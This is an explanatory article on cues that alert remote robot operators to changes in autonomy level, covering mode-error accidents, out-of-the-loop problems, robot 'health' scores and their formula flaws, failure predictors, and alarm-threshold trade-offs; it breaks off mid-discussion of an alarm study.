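# Cues that show a robot operator when the level of autonomy is about to change

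## Levels of autonomy and how operators lose track of them

Many remotely operated robots can be driven in more than one way. The operator may steer by joystick, or click a destination on a map and let the robot's software drive, and some robots offer arrangements in between. The *level of autonomy* is how control is divided between the robot and the operator. The level in force at a given moment is the *autonomy mode*, and it can change several times in a single mission. To help operators keep track, designers add cues to the control station, such as coloured bars, text labels, tones and joystick vibrations. Some cues show how well the robot is performing, some show whether the operator or the robot is driving, and some warn that this is about to change.

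Suppose a tracked robot is searching a collapsed building. Its operator has clicked a point at the far end of a corridor, and the robot is driving there by itself. Meanwhile, the operator is on the radio, telling a rescue team what the camera picked up two minutes ago. The robot reaches loose rubble, its tracks begin to slip, and its estimate of its own position starts to drift. On the screen, it is still moving, but more slowly. Only the operator can take the controls, and will soon have to, but does not yet know that anything is wrong.

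The scene is made up, but its details come from real deployments. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes operators at the World Trade Center in 2001 who made mistakes while short of sleep and trying to see through dust and bad light. It adds that robot operators very commonly have to stop to pass information to teammates, which is a good reason to let the robot drive for a while. At Fukushima in 2011, power plant workers drove the robots for hours in hazmat suits after brief training. The robots had autonomous functions, but the workers drove by hand because the industry did not trust those functions.

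### The levels

The standard vocabulary for levels of autonomy comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share control of remotely operated submersibles. Full autonomy was out of reach at the time, so they looked for ways to get some of its benefits without it. Most later papers reproduce a condensed version of their scale, which is reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, at level 8 it informs the human only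 on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human.

From level 6 upwards, the computer does much the same work at every level. The levels differ largely in the cues they give the operator, that is, in what the operator learns about the computer's actions and whether they learn it in time to stop them.

Johnson and colleagues think people have relied too heavily on the scale. Its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later authors applied it to whole missions and teams. They doubt that the levels form an order, because a computer that only filters the options may hold more power than one that picks among them, if the human has no other way of finding out what the options are. They also point out that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation. A car that can follow an empty road but cannot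 handle traffic is fully or half autonomous depending on how one describes the task. This matters in practice for the search robot, which is very capable on flat concrete and incapable on rubble, while the screen shows the same label on both.

Most of the robot experiments use coarser levels. Chiou and colleagues use two, teleoperation with a joypad and autonomous driving to a point the operator clicks. They hold that control should go to whichever is more capable at that moment, the human or the software. Depending on the design, the operator, the robot or either of them may start a switch. But when they analysed earlier experiments in which operators alone decided, they found three reasons for switching: the situation called for it, performance was dropping, or the operator had a preferred level and drifted back to it. That preference might reflect distrust of the software or a liking for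 being in charge. A switch alone is therefore poor evidence that anything had gone wrong.

### Acting on the wrong mode

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the active one. Typing with caps lock on is a common example. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in the loss of a Predator B unmanned aircraft near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006.

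The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the pilot's console, one lever controlled the engine's fuel valve, which was open when the lever was forward and shut when it was in the middle. The matching lever on the other console set the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot transferred control to the camera operator's console without consulting the checklist, which required him to push the second lever forward first. The transfer switched that lever from controlling the iris to controlling the fuel valve. Because the lever was still in the middle, the valve shut and the engine stopped.

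The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data, the lower screen did not list warnings in order of urgency, and every fault triggered the same tone. The NTSB concluded that if he had diagnosed the problem quickly, he should have been able to restart the engine, as a Coast Guard crew had done after a similar shutdown in 2004. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

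The board gave the skipped checklist and the lack of an instructor in the control station as the probable cause, so the interface was not solely to blame. Control also switched between consoles here, not between levels of autonomy, but the mechanism is the same. The fatal input came from a lever that nobody touched, which shows that an operator can make a mode error by doing nothing when the machine can change mode by itself.

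In October 2024, the crew of a New Zealand navy survey ship made the more familiar mistake of not realising that the autopilot was still on. According to *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), a statement from the New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF), the ship did not respond when the crew tried to turn, and they concluded that the thruster controls had failed. The NZDF timeline puts the attempted turn at about 6.15 in the evening and the first contact with the reef at about 6.17, at more than 10 knots. The crew disengaged the autopilot ten minutes after that. Nobody died, but the ship sank the next morning.

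A bigger autopilot light might not have saved the ship. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve further factors, including training, supervision and distraction. Still, the error looked like a breakdown from the bridge, so the crew looked for a fault in the machinery when they needed to check whether the autopilot was steering.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper prompted largely by airline accidents, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding how it behaves, and difficulty with prediction. An on-screen label helps operators identify the mode, but it does little for an operator who reads "AUTO" correctly and wrongly believes that the automatic driver can back out of rubble.

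### Out of the loop

Operators can also fail without being confused about the mode. They know that the robot is driving, but when they get control back, they cannot use it well. Researchers call this being *out of the loop*.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation leaves operators unprepared to take over. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who tends to be left with rare and difficult interventions and loses the practice that the easier work provided. After months of monitoring, even an expert who takes the controls may overshoot and oscillate like a novice, and then cannot tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from clumsy handling. Because something has usually gone wrong by the time a human has to step in, the operator needs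 more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment. An operator who is out of practice and busy on the radio has less skill and a heavier workload.

Operators can also have difficulty knowing the current situation. Bainbridge observed that manual plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information to act on. She also cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even a motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it.

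She argues from other people's studies and from plant experience, and not all of her points apply equally well to robots. The half-hour limit has little to do with the search robot, whose operator stopped watching after a few seconds because there was other work to do. Her point about building up a picture before taking control seems to apply much better, as does her remark that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. A robot does this when it responds to slipping tracks with more motor power. Her remedy was that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and many cues are designed to make the failure obvious while there is still time to act.

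An out-of-the-loop operator has usually lost *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. On the rubble, this means seeing that the robot has slowed, realising that the tracks are slipping, and expecting it to be stuck within a minute or so. Endsley and Kiris tested the connection in 1995, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working on the task to passively taking in the system's results.

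The effects of autonomy on an operator seem to depend as much on which part of the task the machine takes over as on how much of it. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of the robot literature, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) associate high autonomy with low situation awareness and a high risk of overtrust. Experimental results are more mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found higher awareness and lower workload when the computer took over the choice among options, though overall performance rose only slightly. Performance was markedly worse when the human and computer generated the options together.

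### Three kinds of cue

A *condition cue* shows whether the robot can still do its current task, such as a health bar that shrinks as the tracks slip. A *mode cue* shows who is driving now, for instance with a label or a coloured border round the video. A *change cue* shows whether that is about to change and how long the operator has before it does, often with a tone or a countdown.

These kinds of cue should be kept distinct because one cannot replace another. The bridge crew of the Manawanui needed to know the mode, but they looked for a fault instead. The Predator pilot knew which console had control because he had just transferred it himself, but he then had no obvious sign that the engine had stopped. A warning before the transfer that it would shut the fuel valve would have helped him even more than such a sign. A proposal made after the accident went further than a cue and would block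 the transfer while the levers on the two consoles are in different positions.

The cues also depend on one another. When a robot starts a change in autonomy because it is in trouble, it cannot signal the change until its sensors detect the trouble. Each added signal competes with the others for the operator's attention. Bainbridge warned early on that many flashing red lights confuse operators more than they help.

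### What experiments measure

Whether a cue "works" depends a good deal on the yardstick, and all the common ones have blind spots.

Experimenters typically measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking the operator where the robot is, which mode is active and what the robot will do next. Because the screen is blank, this is partly a memory test. An operator who would normally have glanced at the mode label gets a bad score for a lapse that would have done no harm. Operators also learn from the questions what to watch for in the next run. Asking the questions while the task continues avoids blanking the screen but adds to the operator's workload.

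Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Operators normally fill it in after a run. A single score for a ten-minute drive can hide the workload in the ten seconds around a handover, which may be when the cue was meant to help.

A second task gives a more continuous measure. Chiou and colleagues had operators mentally rotate three-dimensional objects while also responsible for a robot, reasoning that their answers would reflect whatever attention the robot left free. But operators decide for themselves how to divide their effort, and someone who ignores the robot may do very well on the rotations, so the scores on the two tasks have to be read together. Scores can also improve with practice. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*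 (2023), an experiment modelled on search and rescue, found signs of learning in both the driving and the second task. If everyone in a study uses the plain display first and the new cue second, some of the improvement credited to the cue may come from practice. To address this, experimenters can vary the order or train people until their scores level off.

Trust questionnaires record what people report, and a person can report high trust while keeping a hand on the joystick. A higher score is not necessarily better, because trusting an unreliable robot is hazardous. The useful measure is trust calibration, which is how closely a person's reliance on the robot matches the robot's reliability.

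A *takeover* is the operator's resumption of control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the operator's response. Studies differ on whether the response is a hand on the controls, a button press or the first real steering input, which alone makes it risky to compare times across studies. A short time may also mean that the operator acted before understanding the situation, which is Bainbridge's worry about acting on minimum information. Researchers can check for this by measuring takeover quality, which covers what happens after the response, such as collisions, distance from the intended path, and how abrupt or oscillating the corrections are. The scenario must be chosen well, because in an easy one everybody recovers and the results don't distinguish a good cue from a useless one. Researchers can also surprise each participant with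 a failure only once.

Variation between people underlies all of these. Chiou and colleagues report that in their early experiments, differences in personality, in experience with robots or video games, and in how people explored a map could make the results vary widely. With few participants, this variation can hide a real benefit or produce a chance difference that looks like one. A small robot study that finds no effect from a cue is therefore only weak evidence that the cue does nothing.

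## Measuring the robot's condition while it works

A health bar can shrink only after software on the robot detects a problem. Many robots already report on their own parts. *rep 0107*, an Open Robotics standard for the widely used robot software ROS, has hardware drivers publish data such as error counts and timeouts, by default once a second. On the rubble, however, the motors may turn and the laser scanner may return data while the robot makes no progress. The operator therefore also needs to know how well the robot is driving.

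Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, proposed a way to measure a robot's condition, based on hospital triage, in which staff combine a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level into one score. A robot's *vitals* are readings that tend to become abnormal when the robot is in difficulty, and its *health* is a single number that combines them. Ramesh (2025), in *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, later used these measures to let robots request help or change their own level of autonomy, and to rank several robots by how badly they needed an operator. The formulas are explained in detail below, including two places where they do not seem to do what their designers intended.

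### The five vitals

Ramesh and colleagues treat every vital in much the same way. Software filters the sensor data, reduces it to one reading, and converts the reading into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning likely to do its task badly or break down. The team chose the curves for this conversion by hand, after running preliminary trials and watching several kinds of robot. Because they did not count how often robots failed at each reading, a value of 0.9 means that a reading looks very bad, not that nine robots in ten would fail.

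The software measures progress towards the goal by tracking the straight-line distance left and scoring how closely its recent changes match a steady approach, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team treats a score above 0.3 as normal driving and one below −0.3 as a sign that the robot is stuck or moving away. This vital needs no map because it uses straight-line distance, but a robot that is correctly driving round a long wall can look as if it is failing. For more sophisticated applications, the team suggests measuring distance along the planned path.

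Two of the vitals are timers, and they matter most on rubble. The robot estimates its position in two ways, by counting wheel turns and by combining several sensors. When the wheels spin without gripping, the wheel-based estimate keeps moving while the combined one stays put. The localisation vital counts the seconds for which the gap between the two estimates keeps changing. In preliminary trials, failure became more likely after 4 or 5 seconds. The motion vital counts the seconds for which the robot is practically still (at most 0.01 metres per second) or moving at or above its top speed. The team used a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second. When the robot was doing well, the motion count generally stayed below 3 or 4 seconds.

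The jerk vital detects jolts, which matter because a sudden drop on one side can tip the robot over. It measures the change in vertical acceleration, which the software reads from a motion sensor once a second and smooths. To measure laser noise, the software rearranges a scan into a square greyscale image and estimates the variance of the image's noise. A variance of about 0.7 had little effect on the Husky's navigation, but at about 1.4 the robot was more likely to halt or fail.

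| Vital | Reading | Probability of suffering | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | d, match to a steady approach (−1 to 1) | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(d − b))) | a = −6, b = −0.15 |
| Jerk | j, change in vertical acceleration | 1 − exp(−0.5 j² / σ₂²) / (σ₁√(2π)) | σ₁ = 0.4, σ₂ = −0.9 |
| Localisation error | t, seconds of continuous change | k × t up to 5 seconds, then 1 | k = 0.2 |
| Motion | t, seconds still or too fast | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b))) | a = 1.5, b = 2.5 |
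| Laser noise | n, noise variance | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(n − b))) | a = 5, b = 1 |

The formulas for progress, motion and laser noise give S-shaped curves between 0 and 1, where b sets the midpoint and a sets the steepness. The negative a for progress makes the curve fall as the match improves.

The jerk constants look wrong. Ramesh and colleagues say they chose them to bring the probability close to 1 at a jerk of 0.5, but the printed formula gives about 0.15 there and reaches 0.9 only at a jerk of 1.9. A σ₂ of 0.2 would fit their description, giving 0.96 at a jerk of 0.5. The units do not match either, since the team derives the 0.5 from a tilt of 30 degrees, in radians, while the vital measures a change in acceleration. The preprint and the published letter print the same constants. The team released its code under an open licence, which should show what values the robots ran. If they ran the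 printed ones, a jolt hard enough to topple the robot would have added only 0.03 to the average of the five vitals.

### From five probabilities to one score

To combine the vitals, Ramesh and colleagues multiply each probability by the probability of observing that vital, add up the results and scale the sum:

p = η × Σ P(suffering | v) × P(v)

They set every P(v) to 1, and call η a normalising constant without giving its value. One fifth is the natural choice because it keeps p between 0 and 1. It also fits an earlier version of the framework, by Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin (2021), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, which gave each of its five vitals a weight of 0.20. On this reading, p is simply the average of the five probabilities. Health over a period is then a sum over its time steps:

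H = Σ p × log p

This is a sign-reversed term from the formula for information entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is never above zero, and a lower value should mean the robot is in worse condition.

Suppose the search robot has been motionless for 4 seconds. Its progress score is −0.6, its two position estimates have been drifting apart for 3 seconds, there is no jerk, and the laser noise is 0.7. The probabilities are 0.94 for progress, 0.60 for localisation, 0.90 for motion, 0.003 for jerk and 0.18 for laser noise. Their average is 0.53. With natural logarithms, one time step contributes −0.34 to the health score.

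The next table shows the same robot over time, with jerk and laser noise held constant. Ramesh and colleagues give no worked example, so the readings are invented and the results are calculated from them with the printed formulas.

| Situation | Progress score | Localisation error | No motion | Average p | Health for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving normally | 0.8 | 0 s | 0 s | 0.04 | −0.13 |
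| Just stuck | −0.6 | 1 s | 2 s | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Still stuck | −0.6 | 3 s | 4 s | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Still stuck | −0.6 | 5 s | 6 s | 0.62 | −0.29 |

The average rises as the situation gets worse, as it should, but the health score is lowest after two seconds and then improves while the robot stays still. This happens because p × ln p is zero at p = 0, falls to its minimum of −0.37 at p = 0.37, and returns to zero at p = 1. A robot at p = 0.9, which is almost certainly in trouble, therefore gets the same score as one at p = 0.026.

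The 2021 version had the opposite sign, so high entropy meant good health. Ramesh and colleagues reasoned that a robot in lasting trouble will probably fail, which leaves little uncertainty, while a robot that is doing well may or may not run into difficulty. But entropy is also low when p is close to zero, so the 2021 formula gave a poor score to a robot with nothing wrong. Reversing the sign fixed this, but the new formula gives a good score to a robot that is almost certain to fail.

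Changing the entropy formula does not solve this. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (Swinton, McGookin and Thomson, 2024) averages four vitals for a simulated Mars rover and defines health as 1 minus the entropy of two outcomes, faulty and not faulty. Under that formula, certainty that there is a fault scores the same as certainty that there is none, and the score is lowest when the probability of a fault is 0.5.

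The flaw may rarely show when a robot is only stuck. With equal weights, no jerk and low laser noise, p cannot rise above about 0.64, and even there the robot scores worse than in normal driving. The danger is greater when everything goes wrong at once. If the laser noise rose to 1.4 and the jerk vital worked as intended, p would reach 0.95 and the health score would be −0.05, better than the −0.13 of normal driving. Displaying the average itself would avoid the problem. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) gave eight people a health bar based on the framework. Three felt that its colours sometimes did not match the robot's state, though nothing links their complaint to this flaw.

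### How well the score tracks trouble

Ramesh and colleagues tested the 2022 version by making a self-driving Husky's task harder and checking whether its health fell. In simulation, they covered 10, 20 or 40% of the arena with uneven ground, added one of three strengths of laser noise for seven seconds, or did both. Including an undisturbed baseline, they ran ten conditions of 15 trials each. The baseline trials took 40 seconds on average, with an average health of −0.7. Combining noise and uneven ground produced the lowest averages, from −1.22 to −1.48. The rank correlation between average health and completion time across the trials was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the slower of any two trials always had the lower health.

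They then ran a real Husky through three levels of difficulty, 14 times each. All three had obstacles, the second added a loose tile covered in high-friction rubber, and the third also added five seconds of laser noise. The robot had no motion sensor for the jerk vital, so the score used four vitals. The rank correlation was −0.77. The robot failed to finish two trials at the second level and three at the third.

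These correlations are strong partly because of how the test works. The motion vital counts the seconds a robot stands still, and each of those seconds delays its finish by about a second. The team did not report how strong the correlations would be with that vital alone, so it is hard to tell how much the other vitals and the entropy step add. The conditions also ranged from no disturbance to severe disturbance, which makes the trials easier to rank than if all had been moderately hard.

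The readings within the real-robot trials are more informative because they tie the score to events. At the easiest level, health dipped between 20 and 30 seconds, when the robot met obstacles and slowed down to plan a new route, and then recovered. At the second level, it dropped sharply at around 50 seconds, when the robot reached the rubber tile. It fell below −1.4 when the robot got stuck or could not find a way through. Any cue based on this score could signal trouble that the robot then resolves without help, as it did at the easiest level.

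Anyone rebuilding the measure also has to choose how many time steps to add up, because Ramesh and colleagues do not give the number they used. With natural logarithms, a single step cannot score below −0.37, so an average of −1.48 needs a sum over at least five steps.

### Present trouble and coming failure

The title of the 2021 paper uses the term "predicted" performance degradation, while that of the 2022 letter uses "runtime" degradation. "Runtime" fits the method better. The motion vital passes 0.5 only after the robot has been still for 2.5 seconds, and the localisation vital takes 5 seconds to reach its maximum. The operator can see from these timers that the robot is stuck, but gets no advance warning from them.

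A current problem can still warn the operator of a worse one. Ramesh and colleagues distinguish failures that only interrupt a task from those that end it, and note that an interruption can become a permanent failure if nobody deals with it. An operator who learns after five seconds that the tracks are slipping may be able to back the robot out before it digs itself in. Laser noise is closer to an early warning, since a noisy scan can corrupt the robot's picture of its surroundings before the robot hits anything.

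Showing that health predicts failure would require recording the score at some moment, checking what happened 10 or 30 seconds later, and counting false alarms as well as correct predictions. The 2022 trials were not designed for this, and five failures on the real robot would be too few. Prediction matters for the operator on the radio, because a condition cue that accurately shows present trouble may leave no time to prepare for a takeover.

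### Comparing the robot with what it should be doing

Another way to measure the robot's condition is to calculate how far its performance falls short of what it should be. Chiou and colleagues base their autonomy switching on a comparison with an expert planner, software that supplies the speed the robot should reach when nothing gets in its way. The 2021 version of the vitals included the same comparison. In data from earlier experiments, a running average of the speed error was between 0 and 0.01 when the robot was doing well, and often close to 0.07 when it was in difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues modelled the probability of failure as 1 / (1 + exp(−1000(x − 0.0685))), where x is the averaged error. This gives 0.82 at an error of 0.07, but the curve works almost like a switch, rising from 0.03 to 0.97 between errors of 0.065 and 0.072.

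The motion vital treats every long stop as trouble, so it can raise false alarms when the robot is supposed to stop. A planner that specifies when the robot should slow down or stop can prevent these alarms. But someone has to supply that planner, and the right speed over unmapped rubble is hard to know. Ramesh and colleagues name this dependence on a planner as a limitation, and the speed comparison is not among the vitals they used in 2022.

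Swinton and colleagues compare a rover with a mathematical model of a fault-free one. Both receive the same commands, and software monitors the differences in heading and speed. The team simulated drives over terrain from Mars's Jezero crater and, after five seconds, either put a 10-degree error into the heading measurement or stopped the front left wheel. On a straight route, the heading difference crossed its alarm threshold as soon as either fault began. A winding route was harder because the faulty rover reached its waypoints later than the model did, which sharply lowered its health score. The team concluded that the method needs to cope better with planned turns.

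Their health score also returns to its earlier level once the rover's controller compensates for a fault. This makes sense if the score is meant to show whether the rover can carry on, but it also hides a damaged part from the operator, the camouflage Bainbridge warned about.

### The robot's own confidence and learned predictors

Some robots can also report a measure of confidence in their actions. Mapping software generally provides one for the robot's position, but Ramesh and colleagues did not use it because they wanted the vitals to work with any mapping software. Confidence measures have become more important for robots that learn their behaviour from demonstrations. These robots have no hand-written plan to check their actions against, so researchers look for signs of uncertainty in the learned controller itself.

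Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined two such signs in a system called FIPER. The first is an unfamiliar scene. They train one neural network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on data from successful runs. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar scenes, so its error measures how strange a scene is. The second sign is uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER samples many possible next moves from the controller and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy because a plain measure of spread would also be high when the robot could equally well go left or right round an obstacle. FIPER raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short window.

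The tests of FIPER covered sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped piece into place, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The last two used real robots. FIPER flagged 91% of the runs that failed, on average after about 30% of the maximum run time. It also raised an alarm in 35% of the runs that succeeded. If one run in ten fails, an operator supervising 100 runs would get about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. Raising an alarm as soon as either sign appeared caught every failure almost at once, but it also flagged 95% of the successes.

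Designers usually set the alarm threshold from successful runs, because staging failures can damage the robot. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, sets the threshold so that the score stays below it throughout nine in ten calibration runs. Such a method can limit false alarms in new runs of the same kind, but it does not guarantee how many failures it will catch. The limit on false alarms may not hold in the field either. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons, and a search robot is likely to meet all of them.

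Some methods for mobile robots assess the ground ahead. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), a paper on judging which terrain a robot can cross, describes systems for farm robots that combine camera and laser data with the planned path to estimate the chance of trouble further along it. Their designers did not use them to steer because checking many possible paths took too much computing. According to the paper, methods based on unfamiliarity can also be too cautious, since new ground may be safe to drive on. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained a failure forecaster on 2,000 simulated drives, weighting each error by the harm it could do. Errors count for more when the robot is moving fast, is close to an obstacle or has unreliable sensor data. Two related papers appeared in October 2026, *CUSP* on alarms for off-road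 navigation and *ReAP* on predicting risk from the robot's actions.

These predictors may foresee failures less well than their accuracy figures suggest. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than successful runs usually do. On four of the five FIPER tasks, the clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. On the task with the T-shaped piece, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER 0.71. The clock did well because the experimenters ended a run when the robot succeeded but let failed runs continue to the time limit. In 816 new trials with another robot controller, Li and colleagues raised the clock's score from 0.50 (chance) to 0.97 by changing only the rule for when a run ended.

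FIPER did better when the score rewarded early alarms, and the clock never significantly beat it on that measure. When Li and colleagues considered only runs still going at a quarter of the time limit, FIPER was better than chance on the sorting and stacking tasks, but not on pushing the T-shaped piece. They also tested adding camera data to data on the robot's own position and actions. Over 1,248 trials on two tasks, this improved the ranking of failing runs above successful ones by 0.0035, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had set 0.02 as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice.

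Li and colleagues conclude that useful warning of the onset of failure, and any benefit from people or software acting on it, "remain unestablished". Their evidence comes mostly from recorded runs of robot arms, so it does not rule out better results for a robot crossing rubble, but it does suggest comparing any new condition score with elapsed time alone before relying on it. That would be a hard test for robot health, since two of its five vitals are timers.

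## Turning a condition score into a colour or an alarm

The Robot Health Bar is a small gauge that Ramesh and colleagues added to the operator's display in 2023. It shows the health score on a scale from 0 to 1, and is green above 0.7, amber from 0.5 to 0.7, and red below 0.5. The team chose these cut-offs, like the curves for the vitals, by judgement after preliminary experiments.

Cut-offs have to suit the terrain. In the team's simulated arenas, which had obstacles, uneven ground and laser noise, the score was below 0.7 for more than 60% of the average run, so an operator there could not reasonably treat every departure from green as an emergency.

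### Keeping the signal steady

The Health Bar shades gradually from green through amber to red, so a small change in the score makes only a small change in colour. If the colours had sharp boundaries, a score hovering around 0.5 would make the bar flicker between amber and red. Shading adds no delay, but it doesn't work for an alarm tone, which is either on or off.

Process plants have the same problem with their alarms. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, analysed three common remedies: averaging, delay timers and deadbands. All three reduce false alarms but can make the system slower to respond.

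Suppose the search robot's score updates once a second and drops suddenly from 0.8 to 0.3 when the tracks start to slip. With no averaging, the first low reading turns the bar red. An average of the last five readings falls by only 0.1 a second, so it drops below 0.5 three seconds after the first low reading. Averaging ten readings increases the delay to six seconds. Milder trouble takes longer to show. If the score falls only to 0.45, the five-reading average takes four seconds to turn the bar red. In return, averaging five readings cuts random noise by more than half, provided that the errors in successive readings are unrelated. The averaging delay adds to the delay from the timers among the vitals.

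A delay timer holds back the alarm until the reading has stayed past the threshold for a set time. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, from a specification for industrial software, describes an electric motor that briefly draws a large current whenever it starts, so only a sustained high current is a problem. Similarly, a robot may pause to plan a new route, and only a long pause is a problem.

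A timer reduces false alarms but can delay real ones. In a simple example, a healthy robot's readings fall below the threshold 10% of the time, a struggling robot's do so 90% of the time, and each reading is independent. If the alarm needs three low readings in a row, any three readings from the healthy robot have a 0.1% chance of setting it off. The struggling robot has only a 73% chance of setting it off with its first three readings, and takes 3.7 readings on average. Adnan also analysed a looser rule, under which only some of the last few readings need to be low. If two out of three are enough, the struggling robot's chance rises to 97% and the healthy robot's to 2.8%. Requiring several low readings would help less on a real robot, because one bump can spoil several in a row.

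A deadband, also called *hysteresis*, uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a warning state. The bar might turn red below 0.5 and stay red until the score rises above 0.6. A score wandering between 0.48 and 0.55 then causes one warning instead of repeated warnings. If the entry threshold stays at 0.5, the warning comes no later than with a single threshold, but the all-clear comes later, which may keep the operator driving by hand after the robot has recovered. Lowering the entry threshold to create the gap would delay the warning.

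The OPC Foundation specification allows a different deadband for each alarm limit, so amber and red could each have their own. It also includes a setting that raises an alarm again if the problem lasts too long. This would help an operator who missed the first alarm while talking on the radio.

### Missed problems and false alarms

Even a steady score will sometimes be low when the robot is safe and high when it is in danger. The threshold therefore depends on which of these errors the designer would rather accept.

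An hour of driving might contain 60 one-minute windows, 3 of them dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous windows and gives a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones would raise, on average, 2.7 real alarms (90% of 3) and 5.7 false ones (10% of 57). Only 32% of its alarms would be real, even though it is right about 90% of all windows, because there are 19 times as many safe windows as dangerous ones. If only one window were dangerous, 13% of the alarms would be real.

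The next table shows the same detector with different thresholds, assuming that the scores in safe and dangerous windows follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Dangerous windows caught | Safe windows with a false alarm | Real alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real | Dangers missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 97% | 25% | 2.9 | 14.3 | 17% | 0.1 |
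| As in the example | 90% | 10% | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32% | 0.3 |
| Strict | 70% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 65% | 0.9 |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 84% | 1.5 |

Changing from the example's threshold to the strict one removes four out of five false alarms but triples the number of missed dangers. If every alarm got the same response, the choice would depend only on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The strict threshold prevents 4.6 false alarms an hour but misses 0.6 more dangers, so it is the worse choice if one missed danger does more harm than about eight false alarms. That is probably true for a robot that might be lost under rubble.

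But operators have limited time for alarms. Adnan cites an industry benchmark of at most six alarms an hour on average, and the detector in the example would exceed that with a single robot. After false alarms, operators may also respond less to the next real one.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means responding when it sounds, and *reliance* means doing other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance.

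*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with an alarm for an aircraft's condition, so it is the closest match to a robot health alarm. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of the imperfect alarms made mostly false alarms (three, plus one miss) and the other made mostly misses (three, plus one false alarm). The experimenters told the pilots in these two groups which kind of error to expect.

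When the pilots were not busy, every group detected all the failures, and any alarm made them faster. The differences appeared when a failure coincided with inspecting a target:

| Result when busy | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Busy pilots detected fewer failures with either unreliable alarm than with none. Eye tracking helps explain the results. Pilots in the false-alarm group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then seem to have spent about another 7 seconds checking that the alarm was real. Pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alarm took about 4 seconds to look. But even in quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 19% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots who had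 no alarm. The extra watching did not help them detect more failures.

Each pilot encountered only a few alarm errors, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a test with many more. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while checking a gauge that required mental arithmetic. Half of the 80 trials included a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone aid caught only 8 and raised no false alarms.

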